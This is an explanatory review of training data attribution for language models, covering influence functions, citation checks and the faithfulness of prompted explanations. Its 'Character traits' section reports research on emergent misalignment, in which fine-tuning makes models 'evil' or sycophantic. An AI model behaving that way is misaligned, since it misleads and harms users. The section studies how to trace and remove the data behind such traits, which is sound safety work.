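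The second finding was that a training sentence's influence depends on its word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the office came before the name. When the name came first, the influence dropped, and deleting the office made no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. For a translation from English to Mandarin, one training passage with the English first had an influence of 0.116. Swapping the languages reduced it to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

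Their explanation is that a network represents the input words in its lower layers and computes the exact words to predict in its upper layers. Learning to predict the office from the name therefore changes different parameters from learning to predict the name from the office. However, influence functions only describe small changes near the finished model, so a full training run might still teach the model both directions.

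### Copied text

Grosse and colleagues also tested six famous quotations, including the opening of *Anna Karenina*. For each one, the 100 highest-scoring training passages all contained nearly the same text as the quotation. In the chatbot's ordinary answers, the researchers found no clear case of a copied sentence, and no single passage dominated the scores.

Even when the output is a quotation, each page may affect it very little. The top passage for the *Anna Karenina* line had a score of 0.009, which means that one more copy in the training data would make the line less than 1 per cent more probable, presumably because the model had already seen it many times. The list of pages still explains the output well, because a reader can see the same words in the pages and the output.

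OLMoTrace finds such matches without calculating influence. It searches all the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). In one example, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase was therefore not new, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output.

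Small changes can hide copying from a tool that looks for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but much worse than a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match.

### Facts

Chang and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of facts, searching all 365 million passages that their 8-billion-parameter model was trained on. They used 5,415 prompts, each with a known answer, such as the country where a college is located. For each prompt, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar, which compares gradients, and ten with each of two ordinary search methods. They counted how often at least one of each method's ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one step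 on each retrieved passage separately and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average increase in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word matching was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect on the model. Bad search results don't fully explain the difference. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences already labelled as stating the fact. These increased the probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar selected. This test measures how much the finished model can still learn from a passage, which may be little if the model learned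 the fact early in training.

Many of the influential passages gave grounds for guessing the answer. For example, the model correctly wrote "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have connected the name with Ethiopia without knowing anything about the man. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were noise. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

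Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5 per cent of them, the top ten passages included one that supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were in fact correct. For example, the expected answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "comedian" and the model's answer was "actor", but he is both. More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from incomplete information. The museum chatbot's "six" could likewise come from pages about other museums. If so, a search for an outdated page about this museum would find nothing.

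Across models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often as the models grew and were trained on more text. The passages that state a fact and those that influence the answer may therefore overlap more in today's leading models.

### Skills

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the pretraining data that influenced two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, when they answered factual and simple mathematical questions. They used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 questions of each kind. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

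The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues found answers to the mathematical questions in these documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They did find steps of the answer to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents, so the result was not due to answers missing from the data.

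For mathematics questions, the influential documents often showed a method instead. Code or a formula for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed. The researchers found little such correlation between factual questions, or between control questions that looked like mathematics but required no reasoning.

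The researchers conclude that the models had learned procedures and were not looking up answers. They acknowledge that documents with the answers might be influential but so rare that their sample missed them. I think their conclusion is more likely, because some of the answers were in the sample and still ranked low. However, they tested only simple mathematics and did not search the fine-tuning data, which may contain many worked solutions.

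Liu and colleagues describe an OLMo model's solution to a problem from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. One line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found that line word for word in the fine-tuning data. The match explains where the line could have come from, but it doesn't answer the harder question of how the model selected the right calculation for this problem.

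A list of documents explains a copied sentence better than it explains a learned skill. If every page containing the sentence were removed from the training data, the model would probably no longer reproduce it. But no single page contains the ability to calculate slopes. The model may have learned it from thousands of worked examples, and different examples might have worked just as well. A list can show what kind of material helped, but not what the model learned from it.

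Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this for a simple skill by changing the training data. They studied induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, an induction head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". The researchers used four small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, to score all the training samples from the period when these heads form. The top-scoring samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and database records, and some were meaningless strings of letters.

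The researchers then repeated that part of the training. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the induction heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect. But the heads eventually became about equally strong either way, and they continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples. The most influential samples therefore affected how quickly the model learned the skill, but the model could learn it without them.

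Chen and colleagues also had a language model write code that generated new text with the same kinds of patterns, which made the heads form sooner in models of different sizes. Developers may not always be able to use influence scores this way. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, and that the special value of attribution is to explain why those examples mattered.

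### Character traits

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A developer who notices it will want to know which examples to remove, but using an influence function to trace one bad answer may mostly turn up examples that share the answer's incidental details.

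In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trace a response in which a fine-tuned model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and free-speech laws. They grouped the influential training examples by topic. With an ordinary influence function, the topics included legal terms, tax relief and food. Their own method scores each example by its estimated effect on the model's activation along a direction that represents a trait, in this case "evil". With this method, the top topics were slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

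They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one or five test examples at a time as the query. The four fine-tuning datasets covered extreme opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics, and half the examples in each were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the models weakened both traits measured, evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 for the full dataset and roughly ten times as high for the selected examples.

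A much faster method measures only how strongly each example activates the chosen direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took about 20 minutes. Kowal and colleagues also tried it on a real collection of conversations used to train assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they used only the 5 per cent of conversations that the faster method rated safest, the instruction score was still 67 and the evil score was 0.8. But the faster method sometimes failed completely on the dataset of mathematical mistakes, probably because wrong sums contain nothing overtly evil.

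These experiments traced a trait to fine-tuning data, but the model must already have had some representation of evil for the fine-tuning to strengthen. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of that representation in pretraining. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security, then identified features in the models' activations that had become stronger. Artificially strengthening one of these features in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning produced at most 35 per cent in any of the models.

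Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that caused misbehaviour. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the text therefore seems to matter as well as its subject.

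The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the researchers had to search a different collection of web text and could not prove where the trait came from. The fine-tuning result also doesn't rule out stories about villains as a source. Pretraining on such stories could help a model learn what a villain is, even if fine-tuning on more of them doesn't make it act like one.

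### Styles

Berdoz and colleagues compared facts and literary style in their two small models by measuring how much one training step on selected passages changed the probability of the generated text. For the model trained on Wikipedia, word matching found the most effective single passage. It changed the probability by an average of 159 per cent, compared with 134 per cent for the passage chosen by their own method, which trains the model on its output. For the model trained on literature, the top 20 passages changed the probability by 104 per cent when chosen by word matching and 471 per cent when chosen by their method. They infer that style comes from many passages, which need not share distinctive words with the output.

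The literary model had so little training data that even 20 random passages changed the probability by 43 per cent. A retraining experiment with four generated texts provides better evidence. Removing 20, 50 or 100 passages chosen by their method made the model worse at predicting those texts than removing the same number chosen by any other method.

Aivalis and colleagues traced 1,000 generated pictures to the paintings in ten artistic styles that had been used to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. They ranked the paintings mainly by visual similarity, but also used their database of facts about artists. A generated picture has no artist or date, so they trained a network to estimate from its appearance where it would belong in the database. The resulting scores were better than visual similarity alone at predicting how models retrained on parts of the collection would behave,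 and nearly as good as methods that use the generator's gradients.

This could help an artist identify which paintings in the collection probably contributed to a picture's style. But Stable Diffusion had learned from a huge number of images before this fine-tuning, and the search didn't include them. If someone asked for an impressionist painting, the list would leave out any impressionist works the model had learned from earlier.

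## Do the training examples with the highest scores really cause the output?

An attribution method ranks training examples for any output, even if the top-ranked examples had no effect on it. The most direct check is to remove those examples, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Researchers usually compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random examples. Chen and colleagues' list of examples behind induction heads passed a test of this kind, as did Kowal and colleagues' list of examples that made a model "evil".

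Other lists of high-scoring examples have failed, for any of three reasons. The method may approximate the examples' effects poorly. Two training runs on the same data may differ by more than the effect of the examples. Or the output may depend on so many examples that removing the top few hardly changes it.

### Predicting the result of retraining

Removing the top examples tests only the top of the list. The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores together. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it in four steps:

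1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, such as 1 per cent.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the output.
3. Predict each loss from the attribution scores, by taking the original model's loss and adding the estimated effect of every missing example.
4. Rank the models by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

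The following invented numbers show how this works for the word "six" in the museum summary.

| Model | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 4 |

Four models are ranked one place too high or too low, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, which is high. But the predicted losses differ by at most 0.4 and the actual losses by up to 1.3, so the method underestimates the effects by a factor of about three. The linear datamodeling score doesn't measure this underestimate because it uses only ranks.

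A random 1 per cent of the data also rarely includes any particular page. A method could therefore be wrong about the ten most influential pages and still get a good score, which is one reason to test the pages it ranks highest separately.

The main drawback is the amount of computation needed. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that the score requires hundreds of training runs, which is infeasible for larger language models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models or from fine-tuning.

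### A different question from leave-one-out retraining

Early tests of influence functions on neural networks often found little relation between the scores and the results of leave-one-out retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the scores were mostly accurate answers to a different question. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

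- **Warm start.** Retraining starts again from the original random parameters, while an influence function describes changes near the finished ones.
- **Proximity.** Damping acts as a penalty on moving the parameters.
- **Non-convergence.** Because training usually stops early, some of the change after further training comes from the extra training and not from the missing example.
- **Linearisation.** The influence function replaces a curve with a straight line.
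- **Solver error.** The software only approximates the calculation with the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues treat the first three as differences in the question and only the last two as errors in the answer. They call the quantity that influence functions do estimate the proximal Bregman response function. To find the effect of removing an example *z*, one looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise

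(1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ(*θ*, *θ*ˢ) − (1/*N*) *L*(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2) ‖*θ* − *θ*ˢ‖²

Here *θ*ˢ are the finished model's parameters. The first term averages the Bregman divergence *D*ᵢ over the training examples and penalises predictions that move away from the finished model's. The second term rewards a higher loss on *z*, and the third is the damping penalty, with strength *λ*. Together, they describe how the finished model would change if it had to get worse at *z* while otherwise staying much the same.

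To test this, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the data for several networks. For five image classifiers, the Spearman correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the scores were almost useless for predicting those results. Their correlation with the new target was between 0.52 and 0.99. A small two-layer language model showed the same general pattern, and the largest source of mismatch was that the model had not been trained to convergence.

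If an old web page has a high influence on "six", the score therefore means that adjusting the finished chatbot to predict this page less well would make "six" less likely. It doesn't show whether the chatbot would have written "five" if the page had never been in the training data, which a publisher in a legal dispute would probably want to know. The score is often enough for a developer searching for mislabelled data, and Bae and colleagues found that their target could identify mislabelled examples.

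One could object that Bae and colleagues defend the method by choosing a target that it already estimates well. They reply that retraining is not a perfect standard either, because it mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. Grosse and colleagues adopted the new target for their study of language models. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use to estimate it. This seems right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what would have happened if a page had been left out of the training data.

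### How close can an estimate get?

MAGIC, which works backwards through a recorded training run, predicts the effect of leaving out data very accurately. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that runs differ only in which examples they include. For an image classifier trained without a random 1 per cent of its data, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the size of the effects right, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC, the two methods it was compared with, were wrong by at least a factor of ten.

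The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because EK-FAC estimates something closer to Bae and colleagues' target, so it was partly tested on something it wasn't meant to estimate. But the result shows that adding up individual scores can work in a deep network, at least when little of the data is missing.

MAGIC has several limits. Explaining each output takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. It also requires training to be smooth, which ordinary training often isn't. Smooth here means that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and starting the attribution from there, but then the method can't trace what the model learned in those steps. They tested MAGIC on language models only in fine-tuning, and on Gemma-2B they trained only an adapter.

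Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition itself, since a change in parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour. MAGIC avoids the first two problems because it needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a converged model. It partly addresses the third by tracing how each change affects the loss on an output, but a training page can change that loss slightly without changing what the chatbot writes.

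In a May 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues studied the errors of methods that follow training. They compared the methods' estimates with replayed runs that left out an example. After they corrected for the AdamW optimiser, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, and little came from rounding and other hardware effects. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects, with and without this correction.

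| Model and data | Learning rate | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The correction helps everywhere, but a correlation of 0.28 is still poor. Larger learning rates make each training step longer, so a straight line approximates the step less well, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. In tests on small image classifiers, the ranking of examples within a batch was nearly perfect for the last steps of training and got worse for earlier ones. If this holds for large language models, developers should trust scores for a short final phase of fine-tuning more than those for early pretraining.

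Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On the same kind of small classifier, its estimates correlated with the actual errors at between 0.83 and 0.89. A developer could use it to mark the least reliable scores.

### Two runs on the same data

Even a perfect method can't predict differences between runs that have nothing to do with the data. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

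average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

A better method can reduce only the first part. Suppose the probability of "six" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing the old page lowers the average by 0.002. A single retrained model would then provide almost no evidence about the page's effect. We would have to train about 800 models with the page and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

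Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the random choices. They argue that people usually ask about a particular model, and that anyone who cares about training in general can average over several sets of random choices. This is a good answer for a developer who has kept a record of the run, but not for an outsider. If the page mattered in one run but would not have mattered in most others, people may still disagree about how much responsibility to assign to it.

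Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead ask how the training data affects the whole distribution of outputs over many training runs. An example could make the outputs much more varied without changing their average, and a method that measures only averages would miss this. They also show that influence functions follow from this approach, without the assumption that the loss has a simple bowl shape. This counts in favour of influence functions, but it doesn't make the approximations used on large models any more accurate.

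### Planted examples

Another way to test an attribution method is to add examples with a known effect to the training data and see whether the method finds them. DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, includes two such tests. In the first, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and checked that training on the mixture made models less safe. They then scored each method on how well it ranked the unsafe examples ahead of the rest, with 1 as the best possible score.

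The easier version contains only ordinary and unsafe examples. The harder one adds safe answers to unsafe requests, such as refusals. These are the results when the methods trace Llama 3.1 8B, along with a safety classifier that just reads the examples:

| Method | Without safe answers | With safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS (similarity of adjusted gradients) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
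| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution scores evidently depended on the style and subject of the examples, and the methods often failed to distinguish refusals from unsafe answers. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to delete unsafe data. It is less clearly a failure of attribution, because a refusal may well influence how a model responds to unsafe requests, but in the opposite direction. The labels record what an example contains, not how it affects the model. Jiao and colleagues also retrained a model without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, and the model became safer.

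The second test concerns facts. Word matching had beaten gradient methods in earlier comparisons, including Chang and colleagues' search for passages that state a fact. Jiao and colleagues suspected that this was because the test passages shared too many words with the questions. They replaced names in the passages with related but incorrect ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", which also taught the model a false fact. For Llama 3.1 8B, word matching then found 31 per cent of the relevant passages in its top 50, while gradient similarity found 63 per cent. Comparing internal representations did as well as gradient similarity with less computation.

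A third part of the benchmark uses attribution to choose pretraining data. After 30,000 training steps, gradient similarity averaged 50.3 on seven tests, compared with 49.8 for random selection, and took 11 times as much computation. A simple classifier for educational text reached 50.6. Jiao and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything and people should always compare attribution with simpler tools.

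### Training with and without a fact

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested pretraining more directly. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that showed a particular rule of grammar or stated particular facts. If only the models trained with those sentences learned the rule or facts, the sentences were probably responsible, and a good method should rank them highly.

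For words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative such as "not", removing the relevant sentences from the training data reduced accuracy from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Facts were harder to isolate. A model trained on Wikipedia answered correctly for 20.5 per cent of the facts its data supported, and a model trained without the supporting sentences did so for 17.3 per cent. Removing some facts also helped with others. For example, without "Warsaw" as a competing answer, a model could be more likely to answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers therefore traced only the facts that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, of which there were 261 for Wikipedia.

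They applied three gradient-based methods to samples of about 5 million sentences. To focus on the property in question, they subtracted each training sentence's score for a wrong answer from its score for the right one. Then they counted how many of the top ten sentences had the property:

- For sentences such as "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"), it was up to 86 per cent.
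- For the words that need a negative, and for word order in certain questions, it was up to 51 per cent.
- For "himself" and "herself", it was at most 30 per cent, while word matching achieved 100 per cent.
- For facts, it was at most 35 per cent with one collection of text and 26 per cent with Wikipedia, though word matching did worse.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some of the top sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight, and they think this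 is why the fragments ranked highly.

Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant examples on average. This conclusion is fair, but the experiment shows only that the removed sentences mattered as a group, so some top-ranked sentences may not have mattered individually. It also used small models and only one training run per condition, so differences between runs may have affected which facts counted as learned.

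### Do different methods agree?

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods without asking which was correct. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and used every method to rank 1,000 random documents per dataset.

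Methods of different types mostly ranked the training examples differently, with negligible correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings. Even methods of the same type produced only moderately similar full rankings. These patterns varied little across models, so they probably aren't a quirk of one experiment.

The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same type. Simple gradient similarity predicted the rankings of a full influence function well on this test, although the average correlation between the two was close to zero. This is probably because the test allows predictions to be reversed, so a method that often ranks documents in the opposite order from another still counts as a good predictor. Anyone who wants to substitute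 a method that needs less computation would need to know when to reverse its ranking.

Two methods can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. When they disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, because one may measure the words a training example shares with the output while the other estimates the example's effect on it. But a developer who presents one list as "the" sources of an output should expect another respectable method to give a different list.

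### When no short list contains the cause

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues tried three ways of using the same influence scores. They studied how often four open models, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most ("helpful") and the 2.5 per cent predicted to discourage it most ("harmful"). They then retrained the models with those examples deleted, counted twice or rewritten, keeping the data in the same order each time.

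Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes changed the behaviour in the wrong direction. Using other weights didn't help. Rewriting the examples worked much better: the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones that declined to answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that the models then declined.

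| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting the answers to encourage guessing had the opposite effect. The models that improved also declined more questions that they should have answered.

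Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that influence scores identify examples that can be used to change a behaviour, and that changing the examples' weight is just a weak way to do so. The advantage over random examples supports their view. However, rewriting adds new content to the data, so its success doesn't show that the original examples caused the original behaviour. Deleting those examples tested that, and the scores mostly failed the test. Variation between runs is an unlikely explanation because the order of the data was fixed. Either the approximation was poor or the behaviour had too many other sources.

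The second explanation fits the results in a July 2026 post by Rosser and Lee, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They removed fine-tuning examples that showed a particular habit and retrained OLMo models. For most habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid, filtering had little effect. A model could also have picked up such habits in pretraining, and filtering the fine-tuning data wouldn't change that.

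Planted data avoids this problem by design, so results on it may overstate how well attribution works for natural behaviour. Kowal and colleagues' datasets, for example, contained a clear group of bad examples to find and remove, while politeness or a preference for bold text doesn't come from any such group.

A list can fail in this way even if every score on it is correct. If 20,000 pages each raise the log-probability of "six" by 0.0001 and the effects add up, together they make "six" about seven times as probable, but removing the top ten pages changes its probability by only 0.1 per cent. One alternative is to score groups of documents, such as all pages about opening hours, by adding up the effects within each group. MAGIC's results suggest that this can work for small groups, but its predictions got worse when 20 per cent of the data was missing. Bae and colleagues also found that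 the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more examples. For a large group, retraining the model without it is safer and takes one extra run instead of thousands.

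## How can a prompt make a model explain its output?

Someone with only a chat window cannot retrain a model or search its training data, but can still ask it to explain its output. The table shows four ways to do this for the museum's notice.

| Approach | Sample prompt | Possible answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | "Work out the closing time step by step, then summarise the notice." | "The notice gives two hours, five and six. Six applies only to the café. Summary: The museum closes at five." |
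| Reasons after the answer | Once the summary is finished: "Why did you write six?" | "The notice says the café is open until six, and I used that hour for the whole museum." |
| Worked examples with reasons | "Notice: Library open 9 to 4, shop open until 5. Summary: The library closes at four, because the later hour is the shop's. Summarise the museum's notice in the same way." | "The museum closes at five, because the later hour is the café's." |
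| Supplied documents with citations | "Use only the numbered lines of the notice, and give a line number after each sentence." | "The museum closes at five (line 2). The café stays open until six (line 4)." |

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to give its reasoning before its answer. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022, using worked examples in the prompt. Other researchers soon found that an instruction to think step by step often works too. Worked examples give the user more control over the form of the reasons, but they don't ensure that the reasons are true. Schneider cites a study by Ye and Durrett in which explanations prompted this way contained invented content.

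### Reasons before and after the answer

Most language models write from left to right, so the order of the answer and the reasons matters. Call the prompt *x*, the reasons *r* and the answer *a*. If the reasons come first, the probability of the whole text is

P(*r* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *r*)

and the answer depends on the reasons. If the answer comes first, the probability is

P(*a* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *a*)

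and the reasons don't appear in the first factor, so they cannot have affected the answer.

Suppose the chatbot would give "six" a probability of 0.07 if it wrote the summary straight away. That probability might fall to 0.01 if it first wrote "Six applies only to the café", or rise to 0.6 if it first wrote a mistaken sentence about summer hours, so reasoning first can also cause an error. If the model gives its reasons after the summary instead, it generates them from a text that already contains "six", which makes reasons for six more likely whether or not they influenced the choice.

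Reasons given after an answer can still be correct, and they can affect what the model writes next, such as a corrected summary. Reasoning written before an answer can affect it, but may not have done so. Finding out whether the model would have given the same answer anyway needs a separate test. A diffusion model for text may even fill in the answer before the reasons printed above it, so the order on the page doesn't reliably show which came first.

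### The case for asking

A prompt needs only black-box access, and an explanation of a few sentences takes little more computation than any other short answer. The explanation can also be adapted to the reader. The visitor may want one sentence, while the museum's web editor may want to know which line of the notice to reword. Either can then ask a follow-up question, which isn't possible with a fixed chart of word scores. Schneider considers this interaction important because it lets users choose which details of an output to have explained.

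Users can have the convenience of a chat and still get explanations based on measurements rather than on the model's own account. Schneider describes a system that Slack and colleagues built in 2023, in which a language model translates a user's question into a standard operation on another model, such as changing one input or finding the most important inputs.

Even an unfaithful explanation can help someone check an answer. If the chatbot writes that six applies only to the café, the visitor can check this against the notice.

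### Citations

A citation makes such checks easier by pointing to text that the model didn't write. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind and an early system that gave citations. The software sent the user's question to Google Search and put text from the resulting pages in the prompt. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation. While the model was quoting, the software allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage from the page, so the model couldn't invent the quotation.

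No good training set existed, so the researchers gave an ordinary language model a few worked examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations. People selected the good ones for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that people were likely to prefer, partly because the quotation supported the claim. Raters judged the answers both plausible and supported for 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of questions that called for a longer explanation. These figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent when the system declined to answer the third of questions for which its confidence was lowest.

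GopherCite wrote the claim before the quotation, so the choice of quotation could not affect the claim, though the pages in the prompt could. Menick and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that the evidence describes why the model made the claim. They also warn that a supported claim may be false. For example, an old web page that gives the museum's closing time as six would support the chatbot's mistake.

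GopherCite was a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020 and is now common in search engines and chatbots. A typical prompt contains several numbered passages and an instruction to cite them. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) told models to use only the passages, end each sentence with one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages were not enough. Four models with 7 billion parameters declined between 15 and 52 per cent of the questions, so restricting a model to its sources can leave many users without an answer.

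Other systems search for sources after writing the answer. Their citations may be useful for checking the answer, but they cannot show where it came from, because the model did not have those sources when it wrote.

### How often do cited sources support the text?

Google's AI Overviews, which appear above ordinary search results, are probably the most widely read text with machine-generated citations. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims. They did not address 7.0 per cent, and at least one page conflicted with another 4.1 per cent. For example, one overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited text said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

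In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for 3,611 health questions in September. They estimate that cited pages supported only 56.7 per cent of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8 per cent were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6 per cent) than for low-risk ones (6.4 per cent).

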